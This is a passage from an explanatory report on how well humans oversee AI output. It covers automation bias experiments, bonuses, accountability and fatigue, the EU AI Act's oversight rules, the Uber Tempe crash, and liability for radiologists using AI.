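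Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reported a moderate amount of double-checking, averaging 3.41 on a scale with a midpoint of about 3. Of these respondents, 38.9% said high stakes prompted them to check. Some users thus seem to adjust their effort to L, as the inequality predicts, but most didn't name stakes as a reason.

According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of people across 27 markets always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% use chatbots for news at all, and among them the share is 42%, Press Gazette reports, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. Of the chatbot users who click through, 44% do so to verify the facts and 51% to get more detail, according to The Decoder.

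People may also overstate how often they click. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) measured how often participants in a user study used the references in chatbot answers. They moved the pointer over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates among the chatbots tested. Satisfaction with the answers was still mostly high. Participants asking questions for a study have less reason to follow a link than someone choosing a medicine, so these rates may understate how often people click when the question is important.

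Logs of real conversations show how actual users behave but miss checks made elsewhere. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in January. When Claude produced finished work, such as a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts within the conversation and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Polished work may discourage questions, but users may also be checking it outside the conversation, for example by running the app or showing the document to a colleague.

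Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on information search, some participants tended to verify answers and others tended not to, whatever the context. People who already trusted chatbots were less inclined to consult outside sources. Those who knew more about chatbots didn't check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. If checking is largely a personal habit, the screening of study participants probably selects for people who check, while users of a publicly available chatbot aren't screened.

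## Experiments that vary pay, accountability and workload

Paid testers and real users of a coding agent differ in several ways, so comparing the two groups can't show which difference matters. An experiment can test one difference by changing a single condition and keeping the rest the same. Researchers have varied bonuses, the kind of scrutiny people expect, and the length and monotony of the task. Most of the participants were students or online workers, but some experiments tested pilots, teachers and airport screeners.

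### Bonuses for accuracy

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of pay, reported in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 Americans on Prolific to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. For each of ten tables, participants marked a suggested value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

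All participants earned £1.95, and half also learned, just before they started, that the most accurate 10% would get another £0.75. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to the share of errors that people missed. But someone with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence from it, less than 4% of the basic pay, and could not tell how well the others were doing.

Another explanation, suggested by Beck and colleagues, is that people were already trying hard and the task was difficult. Participants caught 82% of miscopied numbers, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught just 31% of the errors they could recognise only by applying the definitions in the instructions. A bonus raises L in the inequality p × d × L > c, but that makes little difference if d is close to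 zero because the checker can't recognise the error.

A bigger bonus on easier terms had a small effect. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, paid 307 people on Prolific £4.50 each to judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. Some could earn another £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right. Improving from 75% to 85% accuracy raises the chance of winning this bonus from about 53% to 82%. That increase is worth about £0.88, a fair reward in a task that took less than five minutes on average.

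Participants with the bonus were right 80.1% of the time, compared with 78.2% for those without it. They also spent 3.14 seconds on each photograph instead of 2.47, which added just over a minute in total. The accuracy gain is uncertain, because it shrank to one point and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how difficult people found the photographs and how helpful they found the instructions. The participants had no AI suggestions to check, so the result is about careful judgment in general.

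Instructions affected accuracy more than pay did. People with detailed rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for people who knew only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Some of this gap arose because a researcher had used the detailed rules to decide which answers were correct. Under those rules a ramp without a handrail was not barrier-free, which nobody could have guessed from the general instruction. But raters who have to meet a client's unclear standards are in much the same position, and a bonus would not make those standards clearer.

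People may also make less effort when an AI system appears confident, even if they are paid for accuracy. In an experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants earned rewards for correctly judging whether statements were true. They could see an AI system's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they made less effort when that estimate was close to 0% or 100%. The inequality predicts this, because p, the chance that there is an error to find, is lower when a usually reliable AI is confident.

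The reduced effort did little harm to participants' own assessments. Their bigger problem was that they followed the AI too little. When an AI with accurate probabilities gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, anyone who accepts that verdict will be right 95% of the time. Participants did worse than this when the AI was confident, because they gave too much weight to their own impressions. Agarwal and colleagues attribute at least 7.7% of participants' mistakes to poorly combining their own assessments with the AI's.

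Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people the rest worked best. Showing people the AI's estimates for those cases made no measurable difference. Less effort therefore does not prove worse oversight, and an experiment needs to measure the errors that get through as well as the time people spend.

Bonuses of the size used in studies seem to change error detection by a couple of percentage points at most on tasks like these. They may do more when people can find a mistake just by being more careful. In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, anyone could check an answer by tracing the route, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when accuracy paid more. None of these experiments put a salary or a job at stake, so they can't show that money would affect deployed supervisors just as little.

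### Making rejection more work

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect. The other half also had to find the right value in the table and type it in. This second group rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones.

People who had to supply a value were 68% accurate overall, compared with 66% for those who didn't, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The extra work led them to miss more errors, but it also discouraged them from rejecting correct suggestions, which made up for the misses. A manager who looked only at accuracy would not see that the detection rate had fallen.

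The same kind of extra effort deterred the moderators in India who avoided an action because it took two more steps. Beck and colleagues recommend having some people judge whether suggestions are right and others correct the rejected ones. Studies in which rejecting an answer takes one click do not include this extra effort.

### Accountability for speed, accuracy or independence

Research on automation bias began with cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced when something needed a response, but it failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (a 59% detection rate), while students without it missed 0.18 (97%).

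The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though they knew that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right. On average, they underestimated the aid's reliability, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. As in breast screening, people with the aid did better overall than people without it (they handled 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84) but missed more of what the aid missed.

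In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability as a remedy. They gave students a similar task and made them answerable for different aspects of their performance. Those answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Those answerable for something else, such as response speed, did not get the same benefit.

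A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the experimenters held them accountable.

Professionals may react differently to accountability. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the experimenters had not created that feeling, so it may be more common among careful pilots.

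One likely reason for the difference is that students in an experiment start with nothing at stake, while professional pilots already answer to an employer and a licensing authority, so an experimenter's questions add little accountability. If so, the student experiments show how much it matters when a study leaves accountability out, but they may overstate the benefit of adding more in a workplace.

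The benefit also depends on what the assessor can see. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, one of whom later withdrew, for what they took to be an ordinary job. Each sorted 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories for $10. After choosing a category, the worker saw an AI system's suggestion and could switch to it. The workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, that a human resources specialist would assess them, and that 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay.

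The specialist saw how accurate each worker's final answers were and, for two-thirds of the workers, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers were more reluctant to switch when the specialist could see it, and their work got worse.

| | Only accuracy visible | Accuracy and use of AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% of photographs | 26.2% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

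For one worker, that means about two fewer switches and between one and two more mistakes in 50 photographs. The workers whose use of AI was visible did not become better at spotting bad suggestions. Almog simulated workers in the first group turning down a random 14% of the suggestions they had accepted, and the resulting accuracy was almost the same as that of the workers whose use was visible. Those workers also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, without getting more of them right.

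Everyone in this experiment was accountable for accuracy, and the specialist was told to consider only that. The workers knew this and still worried about seeming to lean on the AI. Telling some of them that the specialist already knew about their good record on Upwork made no difference. Their worry had some basis, as Almog found when he later asked returning workers to rate one another's records and paid them more for favouring people who went on to be accurate. They marked a colleague down slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer.

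In the inequality, L is the checker's personal loss, so it depends on what other people notice and punish. If they punish wrong final answers, careful checking protects the checker. If they punish slow work, each check makes punishment more likely. If they punish agreement with the AI, the checker has a reason to reject its answers even when they are right.

If 15 of 100 AI suggestions are wrong and a worker rejects 20 at random, the worker will on average catch three wrong suggestions and discard 17 good ones. If fear of looking lazy leads the same worker to reject 30 at random, those averages rise to 4.5 and 25.5. The detection rate increases from 20% to 30%, but the work is worse. Staff at naviHealth faced the opposite pressure, because they had to stay close to an algorithm's forecasts.

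### Teachers who knew the right grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether the source of an error affects professionals' willingness to correct it. They recruited 1,339 working Greek teachers through school email lists and professional forums. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10, then entered the grade they thought it deserved. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the fair grade was easy to work out. It was 8 in versions with four right answers and 2 in versions with only one. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and half read that an AI system had.

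The table gives the average distance between the teachers' own grades and the fair grade.

| | Grade attributed to a colleague | Grade attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less fully when they thought it came from an AI system than when they thought it came from a colleague. Adjusted for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and regions, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance for a colleague's grade. For lenient grades, the difference could easily be due to chance.

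Three-tenths of a point hardly matters for one exercise, but a student whose work an AI system regularly marked too low would lose it each time. The result also shows that reviewers can leave a grade wrong even when they have the knowledge to correct it. These trained teachers had the correct marking in front of them, but on average they left a harsh grade well over a point too low, whoever had given it.

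In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the effect by arguing that people take strictness as a sign of competence but don't give a lenient AI the same benefit of the doubt. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after they had changed the grade, so they may have been justifying that decision. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient cases, though the gap was smaller in the harsh one.

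Goulas and colleagues varied the label on the grade but not the teachers' accountability. No real student received these grades, and no parent or head teacher would ask about them. Each completed survey earned €0.50 for charity. In a school, a teacher who leaves a harsh AI grade unchanged might have to defend it to an angry parent. That could make the teacher check more carefully, but the teacher could also find it easier to blame the software. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

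### Attention over a long task

People also miss more when they have been watching for a long time. In Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, observers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and responded whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, but did not get much worse after that. A short online session would therefore end before most of the decline. Someone who monitors an agent's log for a rare failure has a similar job, although watching a dial is much simpler than reading code.

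Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, asked whether the length of experiments could explain why participants accept so many wrong AI answers. Many studies give people 20 to 50 similar tasks in a row, which may tire them more than occasional decisions at work would. Their 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with an AI prediction shown above the text. Each block of five biographies had exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track how well participants detected errors as the experiment went on.

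Some participants did all 50 in one session. In a fitted trend, their rate of agreement with wrong predictions rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while the time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. The same people did the early and late blocks, so differences between careful and hasty participants can't explain this rise, though they could explain the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers.

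To test whether tiredness was responsible, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had other participants do one block at a time, with at least an hour between sessions. Agreement with the AI's wrong predictions fell slightly over the ten sessions among those who saw only the predictions, but among those who also saw highlighted words explaining each prediction, it rose about as fast as in the single session. Overall, people in the short sessions did not clearly do better than those in the single session.

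Each of the four groups had only about a dozen people. The short sessions may not have been restful, and participants complained about having so many. People may also come to trust an AI system that is right 80% of the time, however many breaks they take. That would be a problem at work too, and it would probably grow over months of use.

Shorter times alone don't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because practice also makes people faster. In the emissions experiment, participants averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest. People who took longer overall were hardly more accurate. Beck and colleagues also found that starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones had no effect on later checking, but they note that ten tables may have been too few for fatigue to show.

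### Rare errors

Errors are harder to catch when they are rare, even in a short task. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among overlapping objects, much as a screener looks for weapons in an X-ray of a bag. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who seldom find a target end each search sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

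In a queue of 1,000 items, ten of which contain an error, a manager would expect reviewers to miss fewer than one of the ten at the miss rate found when half the images contained a target, but three at the rate found when targets were rare. This evidence comes from searching images, so the size of the effect for written answers or computer code is uncertain.

Training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe and three colleagues tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners for *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (2013). The screeners searched simulated bags as part of their final evaluation, so they had good reason to try hard. They still found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when no more than one in 20 did. After the round with many threats, which they completed with feedback on each answer, they did better on another round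 with few. This is a reason for employers to plant errors in real work and tell people which ones they missed.

### Airport screeners and untrained searchers

In *Different Predictors of Multiple-Target Search Accuracy Between Nonprofessional and Professional Visual Searchers* (2014), Adam Biggs and Stephen Mitroff gave airport security officers and members of the Duke University community the same search task, in which an image could contain more than one target. The officers were generally slower but about as accurate.

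Among untrained people, slower searchers were more accurate, while the most accurate officers were those who spent a similar amount of time on each search. A researcher who tested only untrained people might conclude that everyone should slow down, but that advice might do little for officers who already take their time. Researchers can therefore get roughly the right detection rate from a sample and still draw the wrong conclusion about how to improve it.

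Biggs and Mitroff compared groups of people but did not test the effects of the workplace. The officers had no line of passengers waiting and no supervisor watching, and the task did not use most of what they know about weapons and luggage. A task that needed that knowledge would probably have favoured them, just as knowing Python helped the advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*.

DHInsights reports a similar comparison in medicine. The psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues showed doctors an AI system's classification of patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment, along with evidence of who had recovered. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors didn't notice. They seemed no better at recognising the AI's errors than the lay participants in an earlier study by the same researchers. Because the two groups took part in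 separate studies, this comparison is less reliable than the one with airport officers.

### Reweighting a sample

When a sample doesn't resemble the people of interest, researchers can reweight it, which means counting some participants more heavily than others until the sample matches the target group on a measured trait. With education as the trait, reweighting changes an estimated rate by

(share of graduates among supervisors − share of graduates in the sample) × (graduates' rate − other participants' rate)

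Laux and colleagues provide realistic numbers for this calculation, although they measured accuracy in labelling photographs, not detection of AI errors. In their sample, 83% had some university education, and participants with a degree were about three percentage points more accurate. Among the international moderators in *I've Seen Enough*, 80.7% had at least a bachelor's degree. Reweighting the sample to match the moderators would lower its accuracy by about 0.07 of a point (0.023 × 3). If only 40% of the supervisors had degrees, the correction would be about 1.3 points. If education had no effect on accuracy, the correction would be zero, however much the two groups differed in education.

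The same reasoning applies to the effect of changing a condition. In the Upwork experiment, Almog found no sign that people's response to having their AI use visible depended on education, so reweighting by education would leave the estimated effect roughly unchanged. The Greek experiment could be an exception. Teachers with a master's degree or doctorate clearly deferred to harsh AI grades, while those with only a bachelor's degree showed little difference, though Goulas and colleagues advise caution about comparing the groups. A sample with too many highly educated people might therefore make oversight look worse than it is.

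Education may also be the wrong trait to match. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about AI a week before the task. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than people who liked it, and attitude towards AI predicted performance better than demographics did. Matching a sample to moderators' education would not correct for having too many AI enthusiasts in it. Researchers could also reweight by attitude, but only if they had measured it in both the sample and the moderators.

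Reweighting cannot correct for working conditions that no participant experienced, because it can use only results that participants produced. The table gives invented detection rates for people with and without degrees, both in a study without a quota and in a job with one.

| | Study without a quota | Job with a quota |
|---|---|---|
| People with a degree | 60% | 45% |
| People without a degree | 57% | 42% |

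If 83% of a study's participants have degrees, and the detection rate is 60% for those with degrees and 57% for those without, the study's overall rate is 59.5%. Reweighting the results to match a workforce in which 81% have degrees lowers the rate to 59.4%. The workforce's real rate is 44.4%. No reweighting by degree can produce that figure, because every weighted average of 60% and 57% lies between the two.

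Career risk raises the same problem. The closest equivalent in these online experiments was the Upwork workers' chance of a second job worth $20, which is far less to lose than an income or a medical licence. To fill in the right-hand column, researchers would have to give some participants a quota, or plant errors in the work of people who already work under a quota.

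## Laws and cases on who answers for a missed error

A participant in the detective debates who blamed the wrong suspect lost a $0.50 bonus, but people who supervise deployed AI can lose far more. Moderators and raters can lose their jobs over low accuracy scores. A doctor who overlooks a cancer may face a lawsuit or lose their licence. A developer who approves the wrong command can lose weeks of work, and a chatbot user who acts on bad financial advice can lose savings. Drivers who supervise automated cars can face prison. Prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022 after the car, running on Autopilot, went through a red light and killed two people. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the Tesla case was probably the first felony case against someone using a partially automated driving system.

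These are the worst outcomes, and most missed errors have no consequences for the supervisor. L in the inequality p × d × L > c is an average over all missed errors, so a small weekly penalty can influence a person more than a catastrophic one that almost never comes.

### Overseers in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its duties on organisations, not on the person at the screen. Providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

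- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

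The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the earlier date applies to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of health insurance, and the later one to medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly,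 but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

The same regulation weakened a more general duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Many people who supervise deployed AI fall outside the AI Act's description of an overseer. Annex III doesn't cover ordinary content moderation, the rating of AI models or software development. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The overseer the Act describes most resembles a radiologist or a caseworker, and the table shows how much both study participants and actual supervisors can differ from that description.

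| Requirement | Study participants | People at work |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Researchers often want people who know less than the AI | Radiologists have it, but raters may judge answers outside their field |
| Training | A practice round or a comprehension question | Radiologists in the German screening programme learned what the AI's labels mean, while most chatbot users learn by trial and error |
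| Authority | Can reject any answer | Staff at naviHealth risked discipline for departing from an algorithm's forecast |
| Support | The task usually supplies the information they need | Moderators in India had 15–20 seconds per item |

Study participants come closest to meeting the legal requirements on authority and fall furthest short on competence. Many people who supervise AI at work are stronger on competence than on authority, so an experiment can't show whether a particular employer meets the requirements.

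Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of the requirements. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had trained in evaluating AI output, but faulty advice still misled them. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a detection rate that overseers must reach. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight works. An inspector can confirm that a reviewer attended a course and has an override button. Checking whether the reviewer catches errors would require a method such as planting mistakes in the cases, which the two articles don't mention.

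### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people can hold the nearest human operator responsible for an automated system's failure even when that operator had limited control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame. News coverage and the structure of the system can produce this outcome without anyone intending it.

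One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Early headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the substitute the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also put up with a recurring blockage instead of shutting down the reactor to fix it.

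The idea has two parts, limited control and misplaced blame, and a case can fit one better than the other. Elish opens her paper with the death of Elaine Herzberg. When she wrote it, nobody knew whether prosecutors would charge the driver.

### The Uber test driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes her duties. She had to watch the road and the system, hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system in control.

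The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. With each change it disregarded her previous positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid sudden stops after false alarms and to give the driver time to take over. Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies.

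Vasquez's phone streamed a television show for the entire trip. A camera inside the car recorded her looking towards the bottom of the centre console for nearly a third of the trip, including about five of the last six seconds. Her lawyers said she was reading a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

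The investigators also found serious failings at Uber, whose testing division had no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, the division had begun sending out cars with one operator instead of two. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the driver-facing cameras, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's. Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

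Regular checks would have taken little effort. If a driver looks down a third of the time, ten randomly chosen moments of video have about a 98% chance of including at least one such glance, since 1 − (2/3)¹⁰ = 0.98. One glance proves little, because drivers had to use the tablet, but it would give a supervisor reason to watch more. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber did catch 18 drivers breaking its phone policy, and it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

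The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal blame, concluded that Vasquez's distraction was the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020 and pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

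The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly when an automated car endangers someone, but Vasquez didn't need to respond instantly. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she had a clear view of the danger and a working brake pedal. Blaming her was not a mistake. The better complaint is that only she was convicted of a crime, although Uber had decided how many people sat in the car, when it would brake and whether anyone checked on the driver.

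Uber also faced some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, and the state's governor banned it from testing there, according to Meyer (2019) in *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death*.

A felony conviction is a severe penalty, but the possibility of one didn't keep Vasquez's eyes on the road. After 73 runs on the route, the chance of an error on any one trip probably seemed close to zero. The NTSB notes that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, and Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

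### Mock juries and radiologists

No comparable conviction exists for a radiologist who missed something an AI system had flagged, so researchers have asked the public how they would judge such a radiologist. 2 Minute Medicine describes an experiment in which 1,334 American adults each read about a patient or family suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants then answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met their duty of care.

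Just over 56% of jurors sided against the radiologist when the brain bleed case didn't mention AI, and 50% did when an AI system had also missed the bleed, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Each case had five versions, so only about 130 people would have read each version, and the six-point gap could easily be chance. Jurors were harsher when the AI had found the abnormality and the radiologist had not. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that telling jurors how often the AI was wrong reduced this effect.

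Error rates are relevant in court because a court sees only the cases that went wrong. Radiologists in the German screening programme rejected 1,156 of the AI's alerts. Suppose 20 of those women (an invented figure) had cancer and sued. The radiologists would have been right to reject 98% of the alerts, but every lawsuit would involve a doctor who had dismissed a correct warning.

A later experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the way a radiologist works with AI affects how often people find them at fault. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old man or woman with stroke symptoms whose brain scan showed a bleed that the AI correctly flagged and the radiologist missed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*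 (2026). When the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, 75% of participants found them at fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. With about 140 people in each group, that 22-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

The radiologist missed the bleed both times, so the second reading changed the verdict but nothing for the patient. Jurors apparently gave credit for visible effort. Bernstein, the lead researcher, told AJMC (2026) that practices face a trade-off because reading twice takes longer but reduces legal liability. Reading twice may also catch more bleeds, but a mock jury can't show that, and a hospital that adopted second readings for legal protection would have no particular reason to find out.

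The jurors in these experiments are study participants too, with the same limits as the people who judge AI output online. They read a short description and answered alone. Real jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses, deliberate together and know that their decision will have consequences for someone. The direction of the results is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. In any case, doctors are influenced by what they believe a jury would do.

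### Pressure to defer and pressure to override

A radiologist who wants to avoid being sued can simply accept an AI alert. To use invented figures, suppose the radiologist is 98% sure that the alert is false, and that missing a real bleed would cost them $20,000 on average, allowing for the chance of a lawsuit. Rejecting the alert has an expected cost of $400, while accepting it costs them almost nothing because someone else pays for any further tests. Even at 99.9% certainty, rejecting it still costs $20. Any radiologist who thinks only about liability will therefore accept alerts they believe are wrong from their own reading of the scan.

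Accepting every alert isn't necessarily the cautious choice for the patient. Doctors withhold clot-dissolving drugs from patients with a brain bleed, so a false alert for a bleed could deny the drug to someone who urgently needs it for a stroke caused by a clot. In breast screening, accepting every alert would mean more recalls and biopsies of healthy women. The detection rate would look excellent even though the radiologist had stopped exercising judgment.

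Fear of liability may also lead doctors to reject an AI system's recommendation of an unusual treatment and keep to standard care, which is easier to defend in court. In an earlier experiment, researchers from Georgetown University and ETH Zurich gave 2,000 American adults one of four cases in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of standard or nonstandard care. Based on the results, doctors who follow advice to depart from standard care are probably safer from liability than many people think, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Doctors who don't know this may still override good advice.

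So the same doctor might accept a doubtful alert and reject a sound recommendation for the same reason, having considered which mistake would be easier to explain rather than whether the AI is right. The Upwork workers who avoided the AI's suggestions when an assessor could see them did something similar, with much less at stake. Greater accountability will raise the detection rate in some of these situations and lower it in others, and it can make decisions worse in both.

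### When other people bear the harm

By contrast, many supervisors face almost no penalty for missing an error. A moderator who leaves up a threat loses a point of accuracy only if an auditor checks that post, while the person threatened may be in danger. Cigna's doctors signed denials that left patients with the bill, but the patients' lawsuit is against the company. Outsourcing makes supervisors even less accountable, because a member of the public harmed by a bad label would have trouble finding out who approved it.

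End users can be in the same position. Terms of service may make the user responsible for checking an AI's output, but those terms are only between the user and the provider. If a shop owner lets an agent reorganise the customer database and it publishes everyone's home address, most of the harm falls on the customers, who never accepted the terms. Someone who lets a chatbot write a false accusation about a neighbour, for purely personal reasons, has no duties under Article 26 either, though other laws may apply.

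Study participants resemble these supervisors more than they resemble radiologists, because participants and these supervisors both have little to lose. Experiments without personal stakes may therefore predict fairly well how a hurried moderator or a casual user behaves in this respect, but they are a poorer guide to how someone behaves when their licence is at risk.

### Better care or misplaced blame

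The case for personal accountability is that people take more care when they expect to answer for a mistake, as students did in the automation experiments. Accountability can also improve working conditions for people with bargaining power. A radiologist who might be sued has a strong reason to refuse an unreasonable workload, and a hospital that needs radiologists has to take that refusal seriously. But a data labeller in Nairobi who asked for more time per item could lose the work.

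The case against holding supervisors liable is that they control little of what determines whether they catch an error. The employer sets the pace, chooses the system and decides how much information they see. In Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, the car's ordinary emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A driver who watches the road two-thirds of the time, and always brakes when watching, would prevent about 67% of such crashes. Emergency braking that works 85% of the time would prevent 85% with nobody watching, and the two together would prevent 95% if their failures were independent. Volvo's simulations assumed perfect sensors and varied a single crash, so the 85% is not a general success rate. Even so, switching the emergency braking back on would probably have done more to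 prevent the crash than threatening the driver with liability.

Uber's behaviour doesn't strongly support the fear that a company may feel less pressure to make changes like that if convicting the operator satisfies the public. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, before prosecutors had cleared the company and long before they charged Vasquez, it kept the Volvo's braking active and had changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It later phased out the one-second delay. The publicity, the settlement and the loss of its Arizona programme may have been enough to prompt these changes.

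A court can hold both the driver and the company responsible. In practice, they differ in what they can do next time, because the driver can put the phone away but only the company can restore the second operator.
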